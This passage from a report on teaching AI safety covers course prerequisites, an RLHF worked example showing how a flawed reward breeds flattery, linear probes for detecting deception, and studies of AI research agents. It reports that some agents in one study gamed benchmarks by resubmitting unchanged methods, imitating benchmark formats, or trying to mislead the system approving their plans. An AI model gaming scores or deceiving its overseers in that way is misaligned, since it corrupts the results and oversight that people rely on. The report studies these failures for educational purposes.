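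Stanford's common outline reduces the problem, because graders can compare how well each student set out a question and used earlier work. Teachers could go further and grade every project on whether the student stated a clear question, gave enough evidence for the conclusion, and explained what would change their mind. For the last point, an experimenter could name another test, and a law student could name a court ruling or a change in what companies can measure. Graders would still need some knowledge of both fields to judge the evidence, so two graders would be better than one.

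Peer review has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If each CS120 student reviews two projects, some policy students will have to assess experiments they couldn't have run. They can still check whether the conclusion follows from the stated results, and the experimenter learns which parts are unclear to outsiders. But a teacher shouldn't lower a project's grade because it confused a reviewer, if a specialist would understand it.

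### Moving between levels

A sequence helps students reach technical depth only if they take the next course. Jones wrote that many people took both of BlueDot's 2024 courses, but gave no number. He thought separating the project phase might reduce the share of participants who went on to do a project. When BlueDot earlier made projects more compulsory on the alignment course, participants submitted more and better ones, but BlueDot changed much else about the project phase at the same time, so Jones couldn't attribute the improvement to the stricter requirement.

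Losses between courses add up quickly. If half the graduates of each course went on to the next, then of 100 AGI Strategy graduates, 50 would take Technical AI Safety and 25 would join the Project Sprint, even if everyone finished what they started. The real shares could be higher or lower. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, staff also reject more than half of applications to AGI Strategy. They send people who haven't thought seriously about risks from advanced AI to the two-hour introduction first. Anyone can read the course materials online, but rejected applicants miss the discussions, which are the part most likely to help a beginner.

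Other organisers have noticed that people stop after the first course. Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025), in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, wrote that many learners end up "lost at a crossroads" after introductory governance programmes. They were announcing a more advanced course to fill that gap, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem, and they gave no figures.

Defenders of sequences can reply that stopping isn't always a failure. A law student who takes AGI Strategy, decides to work on liability and never studies interpretability has used the sequence as its designers intended. To distinguish such students from those who wanted to continue but couldn't, BlueDot would have to ask participants at the end of each course what they plan to do next and check a few months later whether they did it.

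## Whether shallow technical coverage misleads students

A law student whose only AI safety course is conceptual will keep whatever picture of alignment research it gave them. Some critics think that a course without formulas or code gives a false picture, and that this can be worse than ignorance, because people who know they are ignorant ask for advice. Critics usually make this charge in passing, so the four claims below are a reconstruction, and only some have a clear source.

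- Students come to think that alignment research consists of debate about future scenarios. The Center for AI Safety came close to this in 2022, when it complained that newcomers could find conceptual overviews but no course on experimental research.
- Students mistake words such as "wants" and "deceives" for descriptions of what happens inside a model. This claim extends what psychologists have found about everyday explanations.
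- Students can't tell a strong result from a weak one. This follows from the worry that law students have to take technical claims on trust.
- Students misjudge whether they are suited to the work. Wentworth thinks student clubs bring in people who aren't equipped for the hardest problems, though he objects more to the recruiting than to the teaching.

One way to examine whether shallow coverage misleads students is to compare what they could predict after each level of a single topic: conceptual, mathematical and practical. RLHF is a good example because its formula is short and a teacher can explain the basic idea in a few minutes.

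### Flattery at three levels

Stated without equations, the lesson is that training a model for approval can reward flattery. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to open a third restaurant while his first two are losing money. If raters prefer answers that praise his ambition, RLHF trains the chatbot to praise bad plans.

A student who understands this can already predict quite a lot. Flattery should be worse where raters can't check the answer, so it should affect business advice more than arithmetic. It should decrease if the raters are accountants, or if they judge the advice a year later, when they know how the restaurant did. But the student can't say how common the flattery will become. Many students who hear that developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour would probably guess that a strong enough penalty gets rid of the problem.

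The mathematical version makes that penalty exact. Suppose the chatbot has only three possible answers. Before RLHF it gives a blunt warning with probability 0.6, a gentle mixed answer with probability 0.3 and lavish praise with probability 0.1. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 3. The 3 is a flaw in the reward, because the praise is bad advice. RLHF looks for new probabilities p(y) that maximise

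expected reward − β × divergence from the original model.

The divergence is the average, under the new probabilities, of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y. If the model hasn't changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If the model now praises every plan, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the original probabilities.

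Students can compare the unchanged model with one that always praises. The unchanged model scores 0.3×1 + 0.1×3 = 0.6, with no penalty. The model that always praises scores 3 − 2×2.3 = −1.6 when β = 2, which is worse than the unchanged model, and 3 − 0.5×2.3 = 1.85 when β = 0.5, which is much better.

The best probabilities are proportional to p₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting model answers to individual users, includes a short proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). At the best point, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Raising p(y) slightly changes the total at the rate r(y) − β(ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1), so this rate must be the same for every answer. This means ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula, with the constant set so that the probabilities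 add up to 1. There is only one best point because the total curves downwards everywhere.

For β = 2, the three answers get weights of 0.6×1 = 0.6, 0.3×e^0.5 = 0.49 and 0.1×e^1.5 = 0.45. These add up to 1.54, so the share of praise is 0.45/1.54, or 29 per cent.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt warning | 0.6 | 0 | 39% | 1% |
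| Gentle mixed answer | 0.3 | 1 | 32% | 5% |
| Lavish praise | 0.1 | 3 | 29% | 93% |

A student at this level can predict that reducing β from 2 to 0.5 turns praise from an occasional answer into the usual one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model stays close to the original when β is very large and, as β approaches zero, concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the original could give. An answer with an original probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its reward. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

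The formula also corrects the guess about strong penalties. Praise has the highest reward, so its share rises for every value of β. Even at β = 10, the model praises the plan 13 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent before training. A strong penalty limits the damage, but developers have to repair the reward to reverse it. If accountants rate the answers again and the reward for praise falls to −1, its share at β = 0.5 drops to half a per cent. A thoughtful student could have worked this out from the verbal account, since the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, but could easily have missed it without filling in the table.

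Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that formal modelling is well suited to exposing gaps in scientists' own understanding. Here, modelling makes students decide what "too far from the original" means. It also helps them follow later developments such as direct preference optimisation, which uses the formula to eliminate the reward so that developers can train on people's choices without a separate reward model. As with the off-switch game, students don't need much background. A spreadsheet can handle the exponentials, and a law student could fill in the table without following the proof.

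A class could train two copies of a small language model with different values of β and a deliberately flawed reward, such as a point for every compliment. Students could then count how many of 100 answers from each copy contain a compliment. If the true rate is 29 per cent, the count will usually be between 20 and 38, so students learn that a gap of five answers between two runs may be due to chance.

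They also learn that the formula gives the best possible probabilities, which training may not reach. Suppose the original model gives lavish praise only once in a thousand answers, and the other two answers keep their two-to-one ratio. Under the formula, the praise has a share of about 11 per cent at β = 0.5. But in a short run of 500 answers, the praise has roughly a 60 per cent chance of never appearing, so the reward model never scores it. Students might conclude that the reward was sound, when a longer run would have revealed the flaw. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many of the algorithms used in practice only approximate this objective.

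Professional researchers also find gaps between what the formula predicts and what training produces. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a technique in which developers pause, treat the partly trained model as the new original and continue. According to the formula, two rounds at β = 2 should give the same result as one round at β = 1, so the share of praise would be 59 per cent either way. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but models trained with the pauses did significantly better on the true reward, the quality that the reward model is supposed to measure. The formula can't explain the difference, so the paper also analyses the path that training takes.

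Practical work also leaves gaps. A student who has seen one small model give flattering answers at one value of β, but hasn't learned the formula, has little idea what would happen at another value.

### Words taken for mechanisms

The verbal account of flattery is true, and its predictions agree with the formula, but students may think it explains more than it does. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, partly because ordinary language uses the same words for both. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake among learners, who assume that they understand the mechanism behind a phenomenon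 because they understand what they observe.

In an AI safety course, the equivalent mistake is to think that "the chatbot wants to please people" explains why it flatters them. The sentence is often a good enough summary, and researchers talk this way themselves, but treating it as an explanation leads to bad predictions. A student who takes it literally might expect the chatbot to keep flattering people after accountants have corrected the reward, because a person who wants to please doesn't stop when their pay changes. The formula instead predicts that further training on the corrected reward would make the flattery rare.

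The word "deceives" is more misleading. If the chatbot calls the restaurant plan brilliant, a student may say that it lied to the man. But training could have made the praise more likely without the model recognizing that the plan was bad. To show deception, a researcher would need evidence that the model had somehow registered the plan's faults and answered as if there were none.

Students who know the mathematics can make the opposite mistake. They may conclude that a model can't deceive anyone because RLHF only raises and lowers the probabilities of its answers. But those probabilities don't determine what computation inside the model produces the answers, and that computation could include planning to mislead the user. A philosophy student who asks what would count as evidence of such a plan is thinking more clearly than an engineer who dismisses the question as a confusion about software.

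### What a linear probe can show

Researchers can use linear probes to study what the chatbot has registered. A linear probe scores a model's activations (its internal vectors) along a chosen direction. Suppose researchers train one to tell unsound business plans from sound ones, and it is right 90 per cent of the time on plans that weren't in its training data. A newspaper might report that the chatbot knows which plans are bad and praises them anyway.

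The probe finds information about the plan's quality in the activations, but doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer. Similarly, if a manager dismisses a pregnant employee, evidence that he knew of the pregnancy doesn't prove that he dismissed her because of it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing it. For example, they can shift the activations along the probe's direction, so that a sound plan resembles an unsound one, and see whether the answer becomes more cautious. If it does, the model probably uses something along that direction. If it doesn't, the information may be a by-product of other processing, or the model may have another copy of it elsewhere.

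A student can understand all of this without any calculation. They can then ask of almost any paper on probes whether the researchers only found the information or also changed it and watched what happened. So students on conceptual courses can tell a strong result from a weak one when the weakness is of a kind their teacher has explained.

Other weaknesses are harder to see without mathematics. Suppose each activation vector has 4,000 entries and a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements. Because the probe has more adjustable numbers than statements to fit, it can almost certainly sort them perfectly, even if the labels "true" and "false" were assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the training statements is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and it has to be judged on new statements. A teacher can pass this on as a rule, but a student who knows linear algebra could work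 it out and has a better chance of noticing a flaw that no teacher has mentioned.

Students who have shifted a model's activations themselves may have found that a large enough shift produces nonsense. Before accepting a changed answer as evidence, they would then want to know how large a shift the researchers had used.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is the more general problem of people thinking they understand how something works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a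 question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. A later calculation from two of the original studies found that their self-ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

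A student who has learned about RLHF in words is like someone who knows that a zipper joins two pieces of cloth but not how. Naming a problem with RLHF wouldn't reveal this gap, but explaining each step by which raters' choices lead to flattering answers probably would, because the student would have to say what the reward model learns and what changes in the language model.

The effect has replicated, but it was much smaller in recent experiments. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with participants in the United States and Canada. In the second, 156 people tried to explain one of six devices, and their average rating of how well they understood it fell from 3.47 to 3.11. Another 172 people copied out a description of a bedroom instead, and their ratings fell too, from 3.56 to 3.37. About half of the fall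 therefore came from rating the same thing twice. Across the three experiments, the fall for the explained item was between 0.11 and 0.20 standard deviations. The procedures differed, though. Meyers and colleagues didn't show participants an expert's explanation before the final rating, which may be when people see how much they left out.

People in these experiments also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't tried to explain. After explaining a zipper, for instance, they claimed to know less about how snow forms. So an explanation exercise may make students more modest in general without showing them where their particular gaps are. A law student who fails to explain gradient descent might then wrongly doubt their understanding of an argument about liability.

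General modesty could still be useful to students who have to rely on experts. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions more towards the consensus of economists than towards the same consensus among the general public. But the exercise probably won't settle disputes. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, of studies in which explaining a policy had seemed to make people less extreme. Participants reported understanding the policies less well afterwards, but their positions were as extreme as before. A student who tries and fails to explain how a pause in AI development would work may well still support or oppose it as strongly as before.

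These experiments were about zippers, snow and trade, and the participants weren't taking a course. People probably have the same illusion about neural networks, but they have it before anyone teaches them. To show that shallow courses mislead students, critics need evidence that simple explanations raise confidence faster than understanding.

### Easy explanations and confidence

Some of that evidence comes from research on popular science. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of four studies. Some saw plain-language versions and others saw versions written for scientists. The plain versions were easier to understand, but people also found the studies in them more credible and felt more confident in their own ability to evaluate those studies. Some participants first watched a video intended to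 counteract this bias, but it made no difference. Telling students at the start that the course is simplified may not counteract it either.

Simplified material may also discourage people from asking for help. Fradera, in the British Psychological Society's research digest, describes a study in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave 73 Germans science articles to read, and reports that accessible articles with few details could discourage readers from consulting experts. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for future officials, since a minister's adviser who has taken one conceptual course might decide that the department doesn't need to ask an engineer.

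Greater confidence can be justified, however, because people who understand a summary better should feel better able to judge it, up to a point. Salzmann and colleagues measured how confident people felt but not how well they judged the studies, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra confidence was undeserved.

Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, measure overconfidence by subtracting people's accuracy from their confidence. They also review work suggesting that people with a little knowledge of a subject can be more overconfident than people with none, perhaps because a little is enough to construct a plausible story. A teacher could use the same measure after the lesson on flattery by asking students for ten predictions and how sure they are of each. Students who are 80 per cent sure on average but right only 60 per cent of the time are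 overconfident by 20 percentage points. The teacher could give the same questions to a class that had also done the three-answer calculation and see whether the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller.

Confidence also affects how students judge their own fit for research. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people who watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves, although the video taught them almost nothing useful. A clear lecture on interpretability could have the same effect on a philosophy student, who would see the finished result but none of the failed runs before it.

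Conceptual courses can also put suitable people off. A student who enjoys repairing things and finds arguments about superintelligence tedious might leave after three weeks, without learning that many alignment researchers spend their days on experiments. Neither student can learn much about their fit from reading and discussion. They would learn more from an afternoon trying to fix a broken probe, even if they needed a lot of help.

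### How technical courses mislead

Technical courses can also mislead students, for example by giving the impression that safety is a benchmark score. Suppose a class trains a model until it gives harmful answers to only 2 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test set, down from 30 per cent. The students have learned something real about training, but a model that refused every request would score zero and be useless. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts works. The score also leaves out harms that the test's designers didn't think of and harms from a company misusing an obedient model.

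Students don't need code to learn that progress in AI safety can be hard to measure. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains to general readers that even if researchers reduce the risk from AI systems with dangerous goals, it could be hard to know whether they have succeeded. Barak makes a similar point to students who can program. A conceptual course that spends an hour on this problem may give students a more accurate idea of safety research than a practical course that ends with a ranking of refusal rates.

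*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, by a teacher preparing to give an AI safety course for the fourth time, describes another risk of teaching technical audiences. Students who like building tools may come away more excited about what AI can do than concerned about its dangers. The teacher's remedy is to explain the concepts clearly, use terms familiar from industry and give many examples, without adding more mathematics.

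The post lists four other ways in which a course can go wrong, and none of them is a lack of technical depth.

- Alignment can seem a lost cause, so the teacher recommends emphasising the work people are already doing and how students could join it.
- The subject can lack context. The teacher suggests starting with the foundations of AI and the old debate between symbolic AI, which builds in explicit rules, and connectionism, which relies on networks that learn.
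- Students may object that racist or sexist algorithms matter more, and the teacher would present these as misalignment that is happening now.
- Students may finish with nothing to do next. The teacher would link the material to subjects such as psychology and economics and suggest courses, careers or activism.

These are one teacher's expectations, and the post says the problems had mostly not occurred in the teacher's classes. But they suggest that framing can mislead students at any technical depth. For example, a class that has derived the RLHF formula could still conclude that alignment is hopeless.

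Technical training doesn't eliminate overconfidence either. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education judged their general knowledge accurately but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study. The paper's explanation is that they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten. A machine learning student who passed an exam on backpropagation two years ago may therefore be as overconfident about it as a law student who heard about it last week. More information can also increase overconfidence. Hong and colleagues describe a classic study in which clinicians received information about one patient in instalments. Their confidence rose substantially with each instalment, but their diagnoses became only modestly more accurate.

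Material can persuade readers just by looking technical. Salzmann and colleagues review some studies in which readers found texts more credible when they included references and details of method, the opposite of what their own study found about simple summaries. Students trained to read tables of results might similarly trust a bad experiment because it includes a table.

AI tools may make practical work a less reliable sign of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge, and that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. A student could ask a coding agent to run the whole compliment experiment, submit a neat graph and understand less than a classmate who filled in the three-answer table by hand.

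A purely experimental course also hides how little researchers agree on. CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled framework yet, and says that researchers disagree about its core problems. Some expect AI systems to seize control, while others expect people to lose it gradually. This disagreement affects which experiments are worth running. If the main danger is a sudden takeover, a probe that detects deception could be vital. If people gradually hand over control to systems that deceive nobody, the same probe would find nothing wrong. Alignment research involves more than such arguments, but students are mistaken if they think researchers have settled them.

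## What alignment research asks of newcomers

In the dispute over prerequisites, some teachers say that researchers spend their days training models, and others say that the hardest problems need theory. Advocates of open courses answer that most people who deal with AI risk won't be researchers. Training programmes, employers and recent experiments with AI agents provide evidence about which skills researchers use.

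### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time camp in London for people who want to do technical AI safety work. Its ninth round, with about 30 places, runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA asks for good Python and some basic mathematics, and applicants take a coding assessment and an interview. Those who get in receive about eight hours of preparatory exercises. The call for applicants doesn't mention a mathematics test, proofs, logic or information theory. The previous round, in May and June, had the same requirements.

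| Week | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Deep learning | Train neural networks and study backpropagation |
| 1 | Transformers and interpretability | Build a transformer and study linear probes |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Work through policy gradients and RLHF |
| 3 | Evaluations | Write a benchmark and build AI agents |
| 4 | Project | Spend a week on research with a mentor |

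Most of this is at the practical level, and participants program in pairs on most early days. A student who filled in the three-answer table on flattery would already know the idea behind part of week 2, but would now have to implement it in code.

The curriculum has changed since 2023, when the second round lasted six weeks. According to its organisers, O'Rourke and McDougall, that round included four days on training models across many chips and had no chapter on evaluations. The 2023 and current versions both start with neural networks and backpropagation, so a course that teaches those basics will probably stay useful for longer than one that teaches the current tools.

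Of the sixteen participants who rated the 2023 round, fourteen strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills for their ideal job, and the other two agreed. Twelve felt more confident that they suited alignment work, three were neutral and one disagreed. Some became more interested in governance, which the organisers hadn't aimed for. Those who had hoped to learn RLHF or large-scale training felt they had learned only a little, and would have preferred building things from first principles to using software libraries that hid the details. Wentworth makes much the same complaint about machine learning courses.

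ARENA's recent impact reports open with participants' enjoyment of the camp. The average enjoyment rating was 9.3 out of 10 among 28 participants in the fifth round, 8.9 among 27 in the sixth, and 9.7 among 29 in the seventh, in early 2026. These ratings don't measure how much participants learned. ARENA also names safety organisations that have hired its alumni, but its calls for applicants don't include the number of alumni who found such jobs.

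O'Rourke and McDougall admit that they can't easily tell what participants would have learned without the ARENA camp. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field also has little information about how many graduates of technical research fellowships go on to build careers in it. ARENA's entry requirements are therefore better evidence of what experienced trainers think beginners need than of what makes a good researcher.

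### Older advice on preparation

Nanda and Smith's list for interpretability predates coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. It covers similar mathematics to ARENA's prerequisites, with somewhat more linear algebra. Nanda and Smith thought people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required" and advised them to start research once they had the basics. Their hardest exercise was to program and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early language model. They also wanted students to know about standard deviations and the central limit theorem, which describes how much the average of many measurements varies by chance, though this seemed a minor item at the time.

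*Levelling Up*, a self-study guide from the same period, divided the path to a research engineering job into seven levels, from the arguments about AI risk to original experiments. Its rough estimate was at least 100 to 200 hours per level, or 700 to 1,400 in all. It suggested that many engineers could spend less time on mathematics because software now calculates gradients automatically. The sixth level was reproducing published papers, and one reader quoted a job advertisement in which DeepMind expressed interest in anyone who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours.

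A course with 39 hours of lectures provides 3 to 6 per cent of the total hours in that guide. O'Rourke and McDougall aimed to give participants at least 240 hours. So an introductory course can't turn a beginner into a research engineer, whatever its prerequisites.

### What employers look for

MATS, a research training programme, has twice asked employers what they need. Its *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews, held in early 2024, with senior researchers, leaders, funders and others. At the end of 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises answers from 38 leaders. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports conversations with more than ten hiring managers.

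These sources draw on small samples of people the interviewers chose, and MATS calls its newer report a synthesis of impressions. They also record what employers say they want, which may differ from what makes people good at the job. MATS and BlueDot run training programmes, so they have some incentive to find that people need training. Still, the four sources agree on a good deal, including that the answers differ by type of work.

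In 2024, nearly every role on the safety teams of the largest AI companies required excellent software skills, because new staff had to work in huge codebases. By the end of 2025, some teams were moving towards agents that write whole features on their own, interviewees told MATS. Experienced engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

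In 2024, employers mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who run experiments quickly and use each result to plan the next one. Employers still wanted Iterators at the end of 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. MATS describes research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Hiring managers look for it in recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the applicant, and would give little weight to a good grade in an introductory course.

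Few organisations in 2024 wanted more people whose main strength was ideas. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. MATS also saw few opportunities for theoretical research unconnected to present AI systems, so the theory-heavy preparation that some teachers favour leads to few existing jobs. But low demand doesn't show that theory is useless. A commenter compared asking organisations how many people they need for their ideas to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

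Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI for roles other than technical research. One to three years of experience was also enough for policy work, and legal work counted towards it. Employers had trouble finding people with policy experience, good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. A smaller number of governance interviewees told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works.

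The law student from the start of this report therefore has a plausible route into the field without learning to program. If the machine learning student wanted to work on policy, he or she might need a government placement more than another mathematics course.

### Agents that do the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent takes over an entire research project, which interviews can't show. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

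Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

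The original researchers then reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

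A small test can easily lead a researcher to give up on a good idea. Suppose an agent retrains a chatbot that advises restaurant owners. The old version warns against 60 per cent of bad plans and the new one against 70 per cent, but the agent tests each version on only 50 bad plans. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference, is √(0.6×0.4/50 + 0.7×0.3/50), or about 9.5 percentage points. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if it is at least about twice the standard error, here 19 points. The test would detect the ten-point improvement only about 18 per cent of the time, so the agent would usually conclude that the retraining had failed. With 500 plans for each version, the standard error would drop to three points and the test would detect the improvement more than 90 per cent of the time.

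Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. However, the team repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the result may not hold for long.

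### Agents with a score to improve

Agents do much better when a program can score their work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten known problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results.

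The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. If training raises a model's score on an honesty benchmark from 40 to 70 per cent, it closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An agent that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so it couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

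For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

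The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had a typical random error of two points, the highest would be about five points too high. A reader who didn't know this would attribute some of the agents' luck to skill.

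People also chose the benchmarks, which mattered because improvements that agents made on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. Some agents cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

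In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models wrote 20 reviews of five papers by autonomous research agents. They scored the papers 4.4 and 3.8 on average for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Human experts might have disagreed, but the pattern resembles the one Kirgis and colleagues found.

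### Programming or judgement

One could infer from these experiments that programming matters less as a prerequisite, so courses can admit more people. Like Barak's students, the law student could now ask an agent to run the experiment that counts a chatbot's compliments. Requiring a year of Python for that exercise excludes students for lacking a skill that the agent can supply.

One could also infer that students need more statistics and machine learning than before, because they have to judge what the agent did. Agents produce far more than people can easily check. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the Chen study would take one person about 40 working weeks.

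The evidence favours the second inference for students who will do research. The agents in the Kirgis study managed the engineering but showed poor judgement, and MATS heard that junior engineers accept bad code from agents. This evidence is fairly thin because it comes from two papers and a set of interviews, none of which tested whether a course in statistics makes people better at judging an agent's work.

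Not all the judgement is technical, either. The authors who reviewed the agents' papers made criticisms that call for quite different kinds of knowledge.

| Criticism | Knowledge a critic needs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a few signals and concluded that none could work | Careful reasoning |
| It seems to have picked its main traits by hand | A basic idea of sampling |
| One of its measures may be circular | Careful reading |
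| Its training data were few, with little justification | Statistics |
| In a fair comparison, its method did no better than a simpler one | Machine learning |
| Its contribution repeated earlier work | The research literature |

A law student could make the first three criticisms after an hour's teaching, and lawyers may be good at them. The last three take longer to learn, and the final one takes months of reading.

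AI reviewers could supply some of the missing judgement. In the Kirgis study, they found many of the faults the human experts did. But they listed serious faults among trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important, as a beginner might. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, so the study can't show whether it would recognise a good paper. An outside reviewing tool judged early drafts more favourably, and the agents gave its verdicts too much weight, as a student hoping for good news would be tempted to do.

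A stronger objection, based on the Chen study, is that if agents do as well without guidance from experienced researchers, human judgement may soon matter less too. That may be right for problems with good benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. New kinds of failure also have no benchmarks at first, so somebody has to notice them and decide how to measure them.

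Teachers who want students to do experiments would probably do best to change the programming requirement instead of dropping it. Students no longer need to write programs fluently, but they should be able to read a short one. Suppose an agent reports that compliments fell from 29 to 12 per cent of answers, but its scoring code counts only answers that contain the word "brilliant". A student could spot this mistake by reading ten lines of Python, but not by relying on the agent's summary. Students also need to understand sampling error, fair comparisons and the reason for testing on new data. A bridging module could teach these with school algebra and square roots.

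### Courses that don't train researchers

An introductory course does not have to train researchers. Even MATS relies heavily on selection, because it finds people who are already "90 percent of the way there" more reliable than fast learners who start from scratch. Most of the preparation happens elsewhere, over hundreds of hours. The needs of research justify a prerequisite only if the course is meant to lead fairly directly into research, as Barak's does. In a course for students of every subject, it is better to base prerequisites on the decisions those students will later have to make.

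Future officials may need some of the same statistics, though, because companies will send them the results of safety tests. Suppose a regulation requires a model to give no dangerous answers in 50 attempts. A model that gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of attempts would pass about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If the regulation required 300 attempts, the same model would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A law student could do this calculation on a phone and use it to justify requiring 300 attempts.

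## What studies of students show

Teachers could settle much of the argument about prerequisites by measuring what their students learn, but few have tried. Most published evaluations cover general AI courses. An exception, from Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan, covers an AI safety course whose students had mixed backgrounds.

### An AI safety course without coding labs

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate elective taught in seven sessions of three and a half hours each. In 2024 it had 35 students. It was mainly for master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, but exchange students, including undergraduates, could also enrol. A minority of students had very little machine learning background when they started.

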